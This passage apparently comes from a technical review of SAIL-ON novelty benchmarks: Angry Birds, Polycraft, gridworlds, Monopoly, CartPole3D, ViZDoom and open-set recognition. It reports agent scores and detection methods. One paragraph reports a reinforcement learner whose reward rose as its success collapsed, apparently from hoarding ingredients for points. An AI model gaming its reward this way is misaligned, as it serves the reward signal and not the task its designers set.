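| Dongqing 1 | ByteDance and Monash University | 41.2 | 67% | 3.13 | 24.58 |
| HYDRA | PARC and University of Pennsylvania | 37.8 | 83% | 9.86 | 25.12 |
| BamBirds | University of Bamberg | 36.2 | 6% | 1 | 2.44 |
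| OpenMIND | SIFT | 28.4 | 68% | 1.49 | 26.32 |
| Shiro | NIAD-QE | 19.5 | 5% | 1 | 1.95 |

CIMARRON won, and OpenMIND took the detection award. The two rankings have little in common. OpenMIND got the highest possible detection score, 39, on the upside-down game and the swapped colors by reporting the change at the first novel level every time. But it earned only 3.9 million points on those levels, compared with CIMARRON's 9.2 million.

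BamBirds finished close behind HYDRA with almost no correct detections. It had won the 2019 competition on ordinary levels, and it earned the most points of any entrant on the new egg and the new bird, so its usual strategies probably still worked. Its detection figures, like Shiro's, suggest that it reported a novelty at the start of every trial. An agent that did this would be right only in the few trials that had no normal levels, and its $N$ would always be 1.

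Points alone do not distinguish agents that adapt well from agents that are good at ordinary play. SAIL-ON's own evaluations tried to make this distinction by comparing each agent with a baseline, but the competition ranking did not include that comparison. The competition was also open to teams outside the program. It had fewer trials per novelty than Pinto and colleagues' demonstration, and its normal phases were shorter, so agents had less opportunity to raise false alarms.

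The novelty track ran again in July 2022, as announced in *Competitions* (2022), the program of the international AI conference IJCAI. Xue lists seven novelties, including a slingshot twice as tall, wood that floats on ice, red birds that cannot hurt pigs, and an object list that gives circles instead of the objects' true outlines. OpenMIND was the official champion.

Xue later ran several of the agents on these novelties, with 40 trials of each. The pass rates here come from those runs, not the competition. The NAPPING agents passed just over 90% of normal levels, fell below 40% when the novelty appeared, and recovered to about 80% by the end of the trial. OpenMIND started above 80% and stayed above 40% after the change. By the end, it did better than every other agent on the taller slingshot and on a green egg resembling a pig, but it did poorly on the other novelties. CIMARRON's pass rate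 dropped less at first, then slowly declined. Datalab, which cannot adapt, fell from about 30% to below 20%.

NAPPING had an advantage over the official competition entrants because Xue told its agents when the novelty began, while the entrants had to detect the change themselves. Xue also belonged to the team that ran the competition, so the test was not blind. Naive Adapt, which Xue included in the comparison, crashed when the object list switched to circles because its code required the corners of each shape.

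## Minecraft-based crafting worlds and gridworlds

In the program's Minecraft tasks, an agent has to carry out dozens of actions in a workable order, compared with a few shots in an Angry Birds level. A change that blocks one early action can therefore ruin everything after it. The evaluation team at the University of Texas at Dallas built these tasks on Polycraft World, its own modification of Minecraft, a video game in which players break and collect blocks and craft them into other things. The university first used Polycraft World to teach chemistry and materials science.

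### The POGO task

Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023), in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*, describe two tasks from the program. One is a search for an object in a maze of four rooms. The other, POGO, is a planning task in which the agent has to craft a pogo stick. In its basic form, the agent starts in a walled field of 30 by 30 blocks with five trees and a crafting table, and it must:

1. break trees to collect logs
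2. craft the logs into planks, and some of the planks into sticks
3. craft a tree tap at the table
4. place the tap against a tree that is still standing, and collect rubber
5. craft the pogo stick from planks, sticks and rubber.

A log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. In a gridworld copy of the task, the tap takes five planks and a stick, and the pogo stick takes two planks, four sticks and the rubber. The agent needs five sticks, so it has to craft sticks twice, and it uses 11 planks in all, which takes three logs. It also has to leave at least one of the five trees standing, because the tap needs a tree.

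The designers gave every command a cost based on their estimate of the action's complexity. Recipes with more ingredients cost more to craft. An agent can jump to a distant block, but a jump of ten blocks costs ten times as much as a one-block step, so jumping uses fewer commands but doesn't lower the total cost. A game ends when the agent succeeds, gives up, runs out of time or accumulates a million cost units.

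The agent can request a screenshot or a text description of the map, its inventory and the recipes. It reports novelty with a special command, to which it can add its confidence and a guess at the novelty's level in the hierarchy. In some trials, every reply from the simulator included whether the change had happened yet. In the others, the agent had to work this out itself.

A later version added rooms, traders, and rivals. The full plan then takes about 60 actions. Goss and colleagues wrote a planner for the basic task that can handle trees and tables in new positions. But its planning domain model is handwritten, so it cannot handle a new rule.

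### How a novelty affects the plan

Suppose breaking a tree takes 3,600 units and a new axe halves that. An agent that needs three logs would save 5,400 units, minus the units needed to fetch the axe and the 120 needed to select it. But the old plan still works, and an agent that never picks up the axe sees exactly what its model predicts, so nothing prompts it to look for a better plan. In a harsher version, only an agent holding an axe can break a tree, so the old plan fails at its first step.

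A fence around the trees blocks the old plan too. It occupies the spots where the agent would stand to cut wood, so the agent has to break the fence first, which takes extra actions. The fence also fills the space that the tree tap needs, so an agent that corrects only the wood-cutting part of its plan may get stuck again when it tries to collect rubber.

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which presents a gridworld version of the task, includes two changes to the traders. In one, a trader deals with the agent only if there is an empty square between them. The agent normally stops right next to the trader, so the trade fails even though the agent has the right goods. Moving back one square would solve the problem, but nothing about the failed trade shows that distance is the cause. In the other, the traders are sometimes busy, and the agent should try again rather than conclude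 from one refusal that trading no longer works.

### NovelCraft: spotting new objects in images

Most Polycraft agents could read every object's name from the text description. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) provides images for testing detection by sight, recorded by a Tufts University agent while playing POGO. Of the 53 novelties in the games, 51 add an object, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT, that has no effect on the task. The other two are the fence and a new kind of tree that is more efficient to harvest.

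Earlier tests of visual novelty detection mostly used pictures of one large, centered object. In NovelCraft, the new object may be small or partly hidden, and it appears in only about a quarter of the images from a typical novel game. Feeney and colleagues scored only images in which the object filled at least 1% of the picture.

They trained five detectors, most of them on about 130,000 images from games that they counted as normal. The best by the usual overall measure ranked a random novel image above a random normal one about 75% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. That sounds usable, but an agent has to pick a threshold for raising an alarm:

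- With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the novel images, the best detector also flagged 78% of the normal ones.
- With a threshold high enough that 80% of alarms were correct, no detector caught even 3% of the novel images.

The detector with the best overall score did not come first in either case.

Feeney and colleagues then tried to detect novelty over whole games, using only novelties that affect play: the fence, the tree, and new characters who help the agent or steal from it. They compared a detector that used images with one that used the text description. They hid unfamiliar names from the text detector because these would have revealed the novelty. Combining the two detectors worked best. At a threshold where about 95% of its alarms were correct, the combined detector caught 75% of the novel games. It did so after about 13 images on average, compared with around 50 in a normal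 game.

The 95% figure depends on the share of games that contain a novelty. The combined detector raised a false alarm in 22% of normal games, but more than four in five test games contained a novelty. If only one in 20 had, about 85% of the detector's alarms would have been false.

Feeney and colleagues also tested a simple form of characterization, in which a program groups images by the object they show. The best method correctly grouped 84% of images from familiar classes but only 42% of those from new classes, and it often grouped new objects with ordinary scenes. They did not test general vision-language models, so these figures do not measure how well current models perform on this task.

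### Why researchers built gridworlds

Minecraft is slow for reinforcement learning because it normally runs at 20 steps per second, and an agent gives one command per step. NovelGym's reinforcement learners needed four million training steps before any novelty was introduced, which would take more than two days at that speed. Goss and colleagues removed the speed limit and reached about 550 steps per second, but only about 73 when the agent took a standard screenshot at every step.

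A gridworld is a flat board of squares on which an agent moves, turns and handles objects. It needs no 3D graphics, and researchers can add a new rule with little code. Within SAIL-ON, Tufts built the gridworlds NovelGridworlds and NovelGym, and the Georgia Institute of Technology built NovGrid.

### NovelGridworlds

*NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, offers four crafting tasks on a board that is 10 squares wide by default. The agent has to craft a bow in two of the tasks and a pogo stick in the other two. Each task has 12 novelties, which can change the objects, their attributes or the agent's actions.

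A planning agent played ten games per novelty, with the change arriving in the sixth. It reported every novelty and completed every game. Fences raised its total action cost by 16% to 82%, depending on the task. An axe that doubled the yield from breaking things should have lowered that cost, but never did so by more than about 1%. Fetching the axe took effort, and in some games the agent didn't use it.

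A reinforcement learner trained on the simpler bow task succeeded in 92% of normal games. It then trained for about two million more steps after each of three changes:

| Change | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| The effects of the agent's actions are shuffled | 80% |
| Breaking an object yields two items instead of one | 29% |
| The walls burn and kill an agent that goes near them | 0% |

The second result is odd because the change makes the task easier. The agent's total reward rose even as its success rate collapsed. It earned 10 points for each ingredient it collected and 50 for finishing the bow, and Goel and colleagues suggest it learned to hoard ingredients. The 80% for shuffled actions is less impressive than it looks, because a random shuffle of five actions sometimes leaves most of them unchanged. When all five changed, the agent's reward fell sharply, and it needed around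 200,000 steps to recover.

These results cannot show which kind of agent handles novelty better, because the planner and the learner faced different changes.

### NovGrid's ontology and measures

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) builds on MiniGrid, an existing set of gridworlds with keys, doors and lava. The software lets the agent train normally, then switches to a changed version of the same world at a chosen game. The goal, the number of actions and the format of the observations stay the same.

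Their ontology classifies a novelty in three ways. It can change objects or actions. It can change a property of one thing, such as whether a door is locked, or a relation between things, such as which key fits which door. And it can make the best solution longer (a barrier), shorter (a shortcut) or neither (a delta). They supply 11 examples that cover every combination, including these:

| Effect | Change to objects | Change to actions |
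|---|---|---|
| Barrier | A door needs two keys instead of one | The agent must give the "pick up" command twice |
| Delta | A different key opens the door | The agent can handle only blue objects, not yellow ones |
| Shortcut | Lava becomes harmless | Each forward move covers two squares |

Shortcuts are a particular problem for learning agents. If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key indefinitely.

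Balloch and colleagues propose four measures. Resilience is how much better the old policy does in the changed world than an agent that acts at random, before any adaptation:

$$\text{Resilience} = P_{\text{old policy}} - P_{\text{random}}$$

One-shot adaptive performance is the agent's performance after one game in the changed world. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent needs before its performance settles, and asymptotic adaptive performance is how far that settled performance is above a random agent's. A random agent is much easier to beat than the competent baseline agent in SAIL-ON's own trials.

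Balloch and colleagues demonstrated the measures on a 6-by-6 grid with a door and two keys. They trained an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps, or nearly 2,000 games, and then changed which key opened the door. Resilience was 0.05, and performance after one game was 0.22. The agent needed about 300,000 more steps, over half as many as in the original training, to settle at a reward of about 0.8, which was below its earlier level. It had no special means of adapting, and the researchers intended it as a lower bound for other agents to beat.

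### Relearning one step instead of the whole task

A hybrid agent can avoid most of that relearning by keeping the parts of its plan that still work. The agent in *RAPid-Learn* follows a plan until an action doesn't have its expected effect, then uses reinforcement learning for that step only. It receives a reward when it reaches a state from which it can carry out the rest of the plan or a later part of it. The agent saves what it has learned and uses it whenever the same action fails again.

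The Tufts researchers compared three versions of this hybrid with two kinds of transfer learning on a larger NovelGridworlds board. The transfer agents started from a network that succeeded in more than 96% of normal games. The table gives the average number of steps before each agent's performance settled, with a range for the three hybrids.

| Novelty | Hybrids | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
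|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking trees requires an axe lying on the board | 1,300–2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must fetch water | 4,400–8,610 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
| Axe and fire together, with axe and water already in hand | 4,020–6,930 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| The agent must scrape planks from trees instead of cutting logs | 1,720–6,820 | 68,600 | 193,000 |
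| Only a new kind of tree gives rubber | 28,500–37,300 | Never settled | Never settled |

Even the slowest hybrid was about ten times as fast as the better transfer method, and the gap was usually wider. But faster learning sometimes came with a lower success rate. On the axe, the hybrid that settled after 1,300 steps succeeded in only 85% of later games, while the two transfer agents reached 90% and 92%. The hybrid version that took 2,350 steps reached 95%.

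The rubber tree is an example of why the agent needs low-level exploration. The agent must stand one square away from the tree to leave room for the tap, but its planning domain model cannot represent that position. After getting the rubber, the agent has a second problem because it cannot break the new tree for wood as planned.

### NovelGym

NovelGym is a more flexible successor to NovelGridworlds. It keeps the board, objects, actions and recipes in separate modules, and a researcher can create a simple novelty by adding a settings file that overrides some of them. Several agents can take turns on the same board. In single-agent mode, the software runs the traders and rivals so that a researcher can train one agent among them. For hybrid agents, NovelGym automatically writes a planning domain model from the settings of the normal world, passes it to a planner, and checks each step of the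 resulting plan.

Goel and colleagues tested four agents on a simplified pogo-stick task with 13 steps. Two were hybrids based on RAPid-Learn, and two were transfer learners. All used PPO, and one agent in each pair also had a curiosity module, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts poorly. All four succeeded in every normal game. The table shows the number of steps each agent took to adapt, averaged over ten runs.

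| Novelty | Hybrid | Hybrid with curiosity | Transfer | Transfer with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking trees requires an axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| Trader needs an empty square between them | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fence around the trees | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| Crafting table on fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |

Goel and colleagues' figures show that the hybrids adapted faster to every novelty except the fire, although their text claims no exception. Plain transfer learning adapted to the fire about twice as fast as either hybrid, but it was more than ten times slower on the fence. Curiosity helped only the transfer agent, and only with the trader.

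The hybrids' lead is much smaller here than in RAPid-Learn, partly because of how Goel and colleagues measured adaptation. An agent had to maintain a high success rate over five blocks of 4,800 steps, so even one that found a solution immediately could not score below 24,000. The hybrids also had an advantage, because they had a planner to complete the task once they got past the failed step, while the transfer agents received a positive reward after the change only for a finished pogo stick.

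The hybrids also ended up with slower solutions, taking 117 to 169 more steps per game after adapting than before the change, compared with 61 to 105 more for the transfer agents. The published formula for this measure has the opposite sign, which would mean the agents took fewer steps, but a fence or a fire cannot make the task over 100 steps shorter. Learning to get past one obstacle does little to train a hybrid to find the best route through the whole task.

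A fifth novelty was a chest containing every ingredient for the pogo stick. The hybrids never adapted to it because they start learning only when an action fails, and no action failed. The transfer agents kept succeeding but finished only three or four steps sooner, so they apparently made little use of the chest either. Like the planner that neglected the axe in NovelGridworlds, these agents benefited little from a change that left their old behavior working.

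Games in NovelGym last at most 400 steps, so even the fastest hybrid needed the equivalent of 166 full-length games to adapt to the fence. A Polycraft trial has only 100 games, including those before the change. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a real-world robot would rarely get that much practice.

### What these worlds leave out

The gridworld experiments mostly measured accommodation, because the learners kept training in the changed world. NovGrid has no measure of novelty detection.

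The RAPid-Learn tests also used a world that the agent could fully observe and where actions had predictable results. The agent's goal never changed, and a plan to reach it always existed. None of the gridworlds has the continuous physics of Angry Birds, where an agent can choose the right action and still miss. Other agents matter in the full POGO task, but neither NovGrid nor NovelGym's five tests include a novelty in which a rival changes strategy or an ally turns hostile.

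A neural network normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so the researchers also helped the learners by reserving some in advance for new objects and actions. NovelGym had room for two new objects. An agent in an open world would have to make that room itself, without knowing how much it would need.

These tests were also not blind, because the Tufts researchers designed both the novelties and the hybrids they tested on them. However, they submitted a broader architecture to outside evaluators for trials in Polycraft itself. Goel, Lymperopoulos and Scheutz built that architecture around predictions and their failures.

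## Monopoly, pole balancing, a shooter game and recognition tasks

A failed action in a crafting world is strong evidence that a rule has changed, but a failed plan in Monopoly is weaker evidence, because dice, cards and opponents can ruin a good plan even under the normal rules. The University of Southern California team ran its Monopoly tests on GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments), a simulator that keeps the agents' code separate from the game so evaluators can change the game without involving the agents' builders.

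### GNOME and the recolored Boardwalk

In Monopoly, players move around a board of 40 squares, buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. A player who owns every property of one color has a monopoly and can build houses and hotels that raise the rent steeply. The last player with money wins.

Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of Boardwalk, the most expensive property, changing from blue to lime green, a color that no other property has. Boardwalk and Park Place, the other blue property, then each form a complete color group, so the owner of either can build on it without acquiring the other. If both properties had turned lime green, they would still be a pair, and play would not change.

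At standard US prices, Boardwalk costs $400, Park Place $350 and a house on either $200. Players must build evenly across a color group, so a third house on Boardwalk normally requires at least two on Park Place. The two properties and five houses cost $1,750, more than the $1,500 each player starts with. After the recoloring, Boardwalk with three houses costs $1,000, and the next player to land there owes $1,400. An agent that keeps to the old rule will leave Boardwalk without houses or overpay for Park Place in a trade.

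Other changes affect the value of properties less directly. Adding dice reduces the income from neighboring properties. Boardwalk is two squares past Park Place, so a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on it on the next roll with two dice, and no chance with three. A set of all four railroads still earns well with extra dice. Another change stretches each of the two tax squares to five squares. A player can then pay $200 several times per lap, so keeping cash in reserve matters more.

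An agent's win rate also depends on its opponents. Kejriwal and Thomas found that one of their stronger hand-written players could do worse on average when a second copy of it joined the game.

### A planner that looks one move ahead

The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, from Arizona State University and Tufts, predicts the state that would follow each possible move and picks the move with the best result. It looks only one move ahead because dice, cards, auctions and trades create too many possible futures, and the evaluators allowed three hours per game. Its builders also ruled out training a large neural network to judge positions because they didn't know which changes the agent would face.

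The value of a state $s$ is the sum of four terms:

$$V(s) = M_{\text{assets}} + R_s + R_l + M_{\text{monopoly}}$$

- $M_{\text{assets}}$ is the value of the agent's unmortgaged properties.
- $R_s$ is the rent it expects to collect minus the rent it expects to pay over the next five turns, given where the players are.
- $R_l$ is the same difference over five laps of the board, on the assumption that players are equally likely to land on any property.
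- $M_{\text{monopoly}}$ is the rent the agent could charge if it put all its expected funds into completing and developing its most promising color group. The agent halves this figure for each property it still lacks.

The last term shows how the agent could respond to the recolored Boardwalk. An agent that owns only Boardwalk normally lacks one property of the color group, so it halves the potential rent. Once it recognizes that Boardwalk is the only property in its group, it stops halving the rent, and building there becomes more attractive.

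Before comparing values, the agent rejects any move that would leave it without enough cash to cover a bad card or the highest rent it could owe in the next round.

To monitor the game, the agent keeps a list of expected rents, prices, dice probabilities and other attributes. The simulator reports some of these directly, and the agent infers others from events, such as how much money a sale brings in. It also tallies dice rolls to update its estimate of how likely each number is. The agent can detect an extra die on the first roll but needs many rolls to detect a loaded one. When an attribute changes, the agent puts the new value into its formula and continues playing without retraining.

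### How the planner did against other teams

An independent evaluator tested this agent and those of other SAIL-ON teams. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three baseline agents. Before the novelty, the planner won 76% of games and the next-best team's agent won 64%. Four equally skilled players would each win 25%.

The evaluation used novelty categories from the program's early list. Class novelties are new kinds of objects or actions, attribute novelties include changed rents and mortgage rates, and representation novelties rearrange the properties or their color groups.

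| Novelty | Detected: planner | Detected: best competitor | Games won: planner | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
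| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The planner won 82% of games with hard representation novelties, more than it won in the normal game, though it correctly detected only 32% of these novelties. Even if it won every game in the trials with a correct detection, it must have won about 73% of games in the other trials. This is probably because only one of the four terms in its formula, $R_s$, depends on where the properties are, so the agent can value a rearranged board fairly well without noticing the change.

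On hard class novelties, it detected 48% but won only 29% of games, while the competitor won 43%. The evaluators kept the novelties secret, so the builders could not say what went wrong. One likely reason is that the formula has no term for kinds of objects or actions that its designers never considered. Detection and performance also diverged in other SAIL-ON tests.

The evaluation did not include a version of the planner without its monitoring, so the win rates do not show how much the agent gained by adapting. Thai and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, made that comparison with a later agent. This agent simulates several moves ahead before applying a similar formula. It also works out what has changed more systematically, using answer set programming, in which a solver finds every set of facts consistent with given rules. Suppose a player with $500 pays the $50 fine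 to leave jail but ends up with $477 instead of $450. The solver starts with every possible fine from $1 to $500 and eliminates those that don't fit, leaving $23.

The solver was slow, so the team used Python code for much of this work in the external evaluation, where the agent raised no false alarms. In the team's own tests, turning off the novelty handling reduced the win rate:

| Novelty | With novelty handling | Without |
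|---|---|---|
| Action | 83% | 76% |
| Relation | 82% | 68% |
| Interaction | 90% | 73% |

Novelty handling raised the agent's win rate by 7 to 17 percentage points, but the agent won most of its games even without it. The agent had no model of its opponents' strategies, so it could not recognize changes in how they played.

The Georgia Institute of Technology agent in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* uses reinforcement learning instead. It stores the fixed facts and rules of Monopoly as networks of linked statements and reports a novelty when a link appears or disappears. It then searches for small edits to its rules that would have predicted the surprising move, and retrains on imagined games played under the edited rules. It therefore doesn't need thousands of real games, but if an edited rule were wrong, the agent would train on games that differ from the real one.

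### Balancing a pole among moving balls

Washington State University's CartPole3D extends the pole-balancing task to three dimensions. The agent can push the cart forward, back, left or right, or do nothing, while balls move around the same walled area and can knock the pole over. The score is the share of 200 time steps for which the pole stays up. At each step, the agent receives 37 to 73 numbers describing the cart, pole, walls and balls, depending on the number of balls, compared with four numbers in ordinary CartPole.

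Novelties can change the number, size or stickiness of the balls, make them aim at the cart, or make them coordinate with one another. Some changes could help the agent. For example, a sticky ball that stays still might steady the pole.

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) reports a blind test that Washington State University ran on an agent from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. The agent uses a copy of the simulator to predict the result of each push one or two steps ahead. It prefers pushes that keep the pole upright and the cart away from the balls.

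The agent detects novelty by tracking 64 quantities, such as the speed of the balls and the error in its own predictions. Its developers recorded 3,000 normal runs and fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve often used to model extremes such as flood levels, to the 100 most extreme values of each quantity. Values beyond the usual extremes count as evidence of novelty. One collision can produce strange readings, so the agent accumulates evidence over many games before it reports a change. A version using bell curves raised false alarms in about a quarter of trials, while the Weibull version raised none.

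The baseline agent was a deep Q-learning network.

| Type of novelty | Correctly detected | Agent's score | Baseline's score | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 100% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Relations | 3% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Interactions | 1% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The agent had no means of adapting to novelty, so its PTI of 0.55 on agent novelties reflects better ordinary control than the baseline's. It got the same result on relation novelties, which it hardly ever detected. Its developers suggest that a future version could start dodging balls sooner after detecting a change. The agent had no lead over the baseline on action novelties, probably because neither could cope with balls that targeted the cart. Fast balls can reach the cart before it gets out of the way.

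The evaluators intended harder novelties to be smaller changes that were more difficult to detect, but the agent detected hard action novelties sooner than easy ones, after only four games instead of about 15. The hard ones also lowered its score the most.

The developers expected changes such as a tilted floor to show up as prediction errors. But the agent's predictions were already noisy, because the simulator gave it truncated positions and velocities. The agent also pooled its measurements of all the balls, which probably hid any change in how the balls affected each other. HYDRA, a SAIL-ON planning agent that repairs its own model, also played CartPole3D.

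### ViZDoom and novelties that software suggests

Washington State also supplied a domain based on ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter game Doom. The agent fights enemies in a space that also contains health packs, ammunition and traps. It can move in four directions, turn 45 degrees left or right, shoot, or do nothing. It scores higher the more time it has left at the end. Coltrane, a planning agent from Charles River Analytics, faced changes in both ViZDoom and Monopoly.

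Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, used the same two games to try a different way of creating novelties. People who invent novelties by hand can get stuck on one idea, such as new kinds of object, and overlook changes to actions or events. In this method, software proposes the changes and a developer selects among them:

1. The developer describes the game in T-SAL, the language that Molineaux and colleagues created for describing novelties.
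2. The software transforms the description to produce at least 100 candidate novelties.
3. The developer reads the candidates and picks a promising one, sometimes combining parts of several.
4. The developer programs it into the game.
5. A baseline agent plays with and without the change.
6. If its win rate hardly moves, the developer adjusts the novelty or discards it.

Everything after the first step took two to four hours per novelty. Describing the game was the hardest part, and mistakes in the description carried over into the candidates. The team's description of Monopoly gave players extra turns after certain dice rolls, a rule its version of the game did not have, so the software suggested novelties that strayed too far from the real game.

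In ViZDoom, the baseline agent won 99.1% of normal games. Bercasio and colleagues then ran 1,000 games with each of six novelties.

| Change in ViZDoom | Games won |
|---|---|
| The player loses one health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| The game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| Moving sideways costs one health point | 31.5% |
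| Turning costs two health points | 0.4% |
| After each turn, the game rotates the player another 15 degrees to the left | 0.0% |

The baseline lost every game after the last change, but the change is less severe than that result suggests. A right turn now rotates the player 30 degrees and a left turn 60, so the player can combine turns to face 12 directions, compared with eight in the normal game. An agent that learned the new angles could probably still aim well, but the baseline had no way to learn them.

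In Monopoly, the baseline won 69% of normal games. A $1,000 payment for passing Go reduced its wins by about a fifth, while a $500 charge increased them by about 5%. When players owed rent only if the property's owner was in jail, the baseline's wins fell by 99.9%. In this version, players left jail automatically after one turn, so rent was almost never due. Few players would have gone bankrupt, and most games probably had no winner.

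That result shows a weakness in the selection test. Bercasio and colleagues call a novelty viable if it changes the baseline's win rate enough, but a large drop does not show that a better agent could recover. They also say that a novelty should reward some strategies more than others. A fair test of adaptation needs novelties that meet this condition, but their experiments did not test it.

### Recognition tasks

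SAIL-ON also had tasks in which the agent only identifies what it observes, such as the object in an image or the activity in a recording. An ordinary classifier that has learned to diagnose ten diseases and sees an image of an eleventh will name one of the ten, whereas open-set recognition lets it answer "unknown". In a simple version, the classifier calculates a score $s_k(x)$ for how well input $x$ fits each known class $k$, and rejects the input if even the best score is below a threshold $\tau$:

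$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k s_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k s_k(x) \geq \tau \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A threshold that is too low makes the classifier label new classes as known ones, while one that is too high makes it reject familiar things that merely look different. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs et al., 2022) gives the example of a dancer in a shirt of a color the system has never seen. The color is new, but the activity is still dancing. Likewise, knocking the camera over makes every video look unfamiliar without changing the activities.

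*Open Issues in Open World Learning* (Scheirer, 2024) describes a four-step strategy for recognition tasks that lets a classifier learn from unfamiliar inputs instead of only rejecting them. A neural network extracts features from each input, a detector flags unfamiliar inputs, a clustering program groups similar ones, and the classifier learns each group as a new class. The system can label a group "unknown class 1" until someone names it.

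Prijatelj and colleagues built a test of this whole process from a large public collection of videos. The system starts with 409 activities, and ten further stages bring the total to 718. At each stage, it first labels the new videos without help, then ranks them by priority for receiving correct labels. The evaluators supply none, half or all of the labels.

As in the Angry Birds trials, accuracy alone is a poor measure. In the first stage after the start, a detector that labels every test video "known" would be right 86% of the time without finding any novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the system's groups match the real activities.

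The system needs labels because its answers don't affect its next input. A Minecraft agent can learn from a failed action, but a classifier receives the next video whether or not its answer was right. The images alone are enough to detect an unfamiliar video, but not to determine whether two groups of such videos show two activities or one activity filmed in two places. Like the smart-home agent, the classifier also needs feedback, such as the correct label or a score, to determine whether an answer was right.

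Agents that act can look for information themselves, while recognition systems have to request it. Holder and colleagues call this a fundamental difference between action and recognition tasks, though their overview gives no scores for the program's image-recognition domain. Labeling takes people's time, so a recognition system also has to choose which labels are worth requesting. Scheirer suggests that mobile robots might help connect the two kinds of task. A robot that doesn't recognize an object can move closer or pick it up.

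## Repairing a planner's model of the world

The Colorado agent for CartPole3D compared its predictions with what happened but could only report a mismatch. Other SAIL-ON agents also changed the model that produced the wrong prediction.

An explicit model is practical to repair because its parts are separate. In a model of Angry Birds, one rule covers how gravity bends a bird's flight and another covers how the bird bounces off a hard surface. If birds start to fall short but bounce as usual, the agent can correct the first rule and keep the second.

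Planning agents already had two standard responses to a failed plan. Replanning computes a new plan from the current situation, and plan repair patches the old one. Neither changes the agent's model of the world. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023), which applies model repair in a military simulator, points out that both methods fail repeatedly once the world has changed, as happened with the robot that kept planning to walk through the door.

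Sometimes the model's rules are right and the agent is only missing a fact. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) describes an agent that responds to surprises by working out what must have happened unseen. That is enough if somebody has moved an object, but not if objects have become heavier.

Finding a wrong rule is like diagnosing a broken machine. An engineer compares the machine's behavior with its design and looks for the part whose failure would explain the difference. Johan de Kleer helped create the General Diagnosis Engine, an influential 1987 program for this kind of diagnosis, and later worked on the SAIL-ON agent HYDRA, which diagnoses faults in its own model of the world.

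### How HYDRA models a changing world

HYDRA came from PARC and Ben-Gurion University. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe versions for CartPole3D (which they call CartPole++), Science Birds and the POGO task in Polycraft. All three write their models in PDDL+, a planning language for worlds where some things change in jumps and others change continuously. It has three kinds of change:

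- **Actions** are the agent's own choices, such as launching a bird.
- **Events** are instant changes that happen as soon as their conditions hold, such as a bird hitting a block.
- **Processes** are continuous changes that run for as long as their conditions hold, such as a bird's flight.

The agent cannot switch events and processes on or off, but it can account for them in its plans. In CartPole, for example, one process moves the cart and tilts the pole according to their current speeds. The planner simulates this process in 0.02-second steps to find pushes that keep the pole up.

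PDDL+ requires a value for everything in the model, including things the simulator does not reveal. HYDRA's designers therefore assumed some values, such as a gravity of 9.8 and ten life points for each pig. PDDL+ also cannot represent random outcomes, so in Polycraft, where a tree yields a varying number of logs, HYDRA plans for the largest number and replans if it gets fewer.

### How HYDRA decides that something has changed

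After each game, HYDRA simulates the actions it took and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. For a plan $\pi$, a model $D$ and an observed sequence of states $\tau$, the inconsistency score is

$$C(\pi, D, \tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_i \gamma^i \left\lVert S(\tau)[i] - S(\pi, D)[i] \right\rVert$$

$S(\tau)[i]$ is the $i$-th observed state, and $S(\pi, D)[i]$ is the $i$-th predicted state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight because small errors accumulate as a game goes on.

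The formula is general, but the designers chose what to compare in each domain and set a threshold by hand after looking at normal games.

| Domain | What the score compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Position of the cart and angle of the pole | 0.009 |
| Science Birds | 50 for each pig whose survival HYDRA predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 |
| Polycraft | Number of objects, plus weighted differences in properties such as location | 2 |

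In Science Birds, HYDRA has two further monitors. One is a classifier that recognizes the 13 normal object types and flags any object it identifies with less than 65% confidence. It flagged most new objects but misclassified a new orange bird as an ordinary red one, though HYDRA could still play with that bird.

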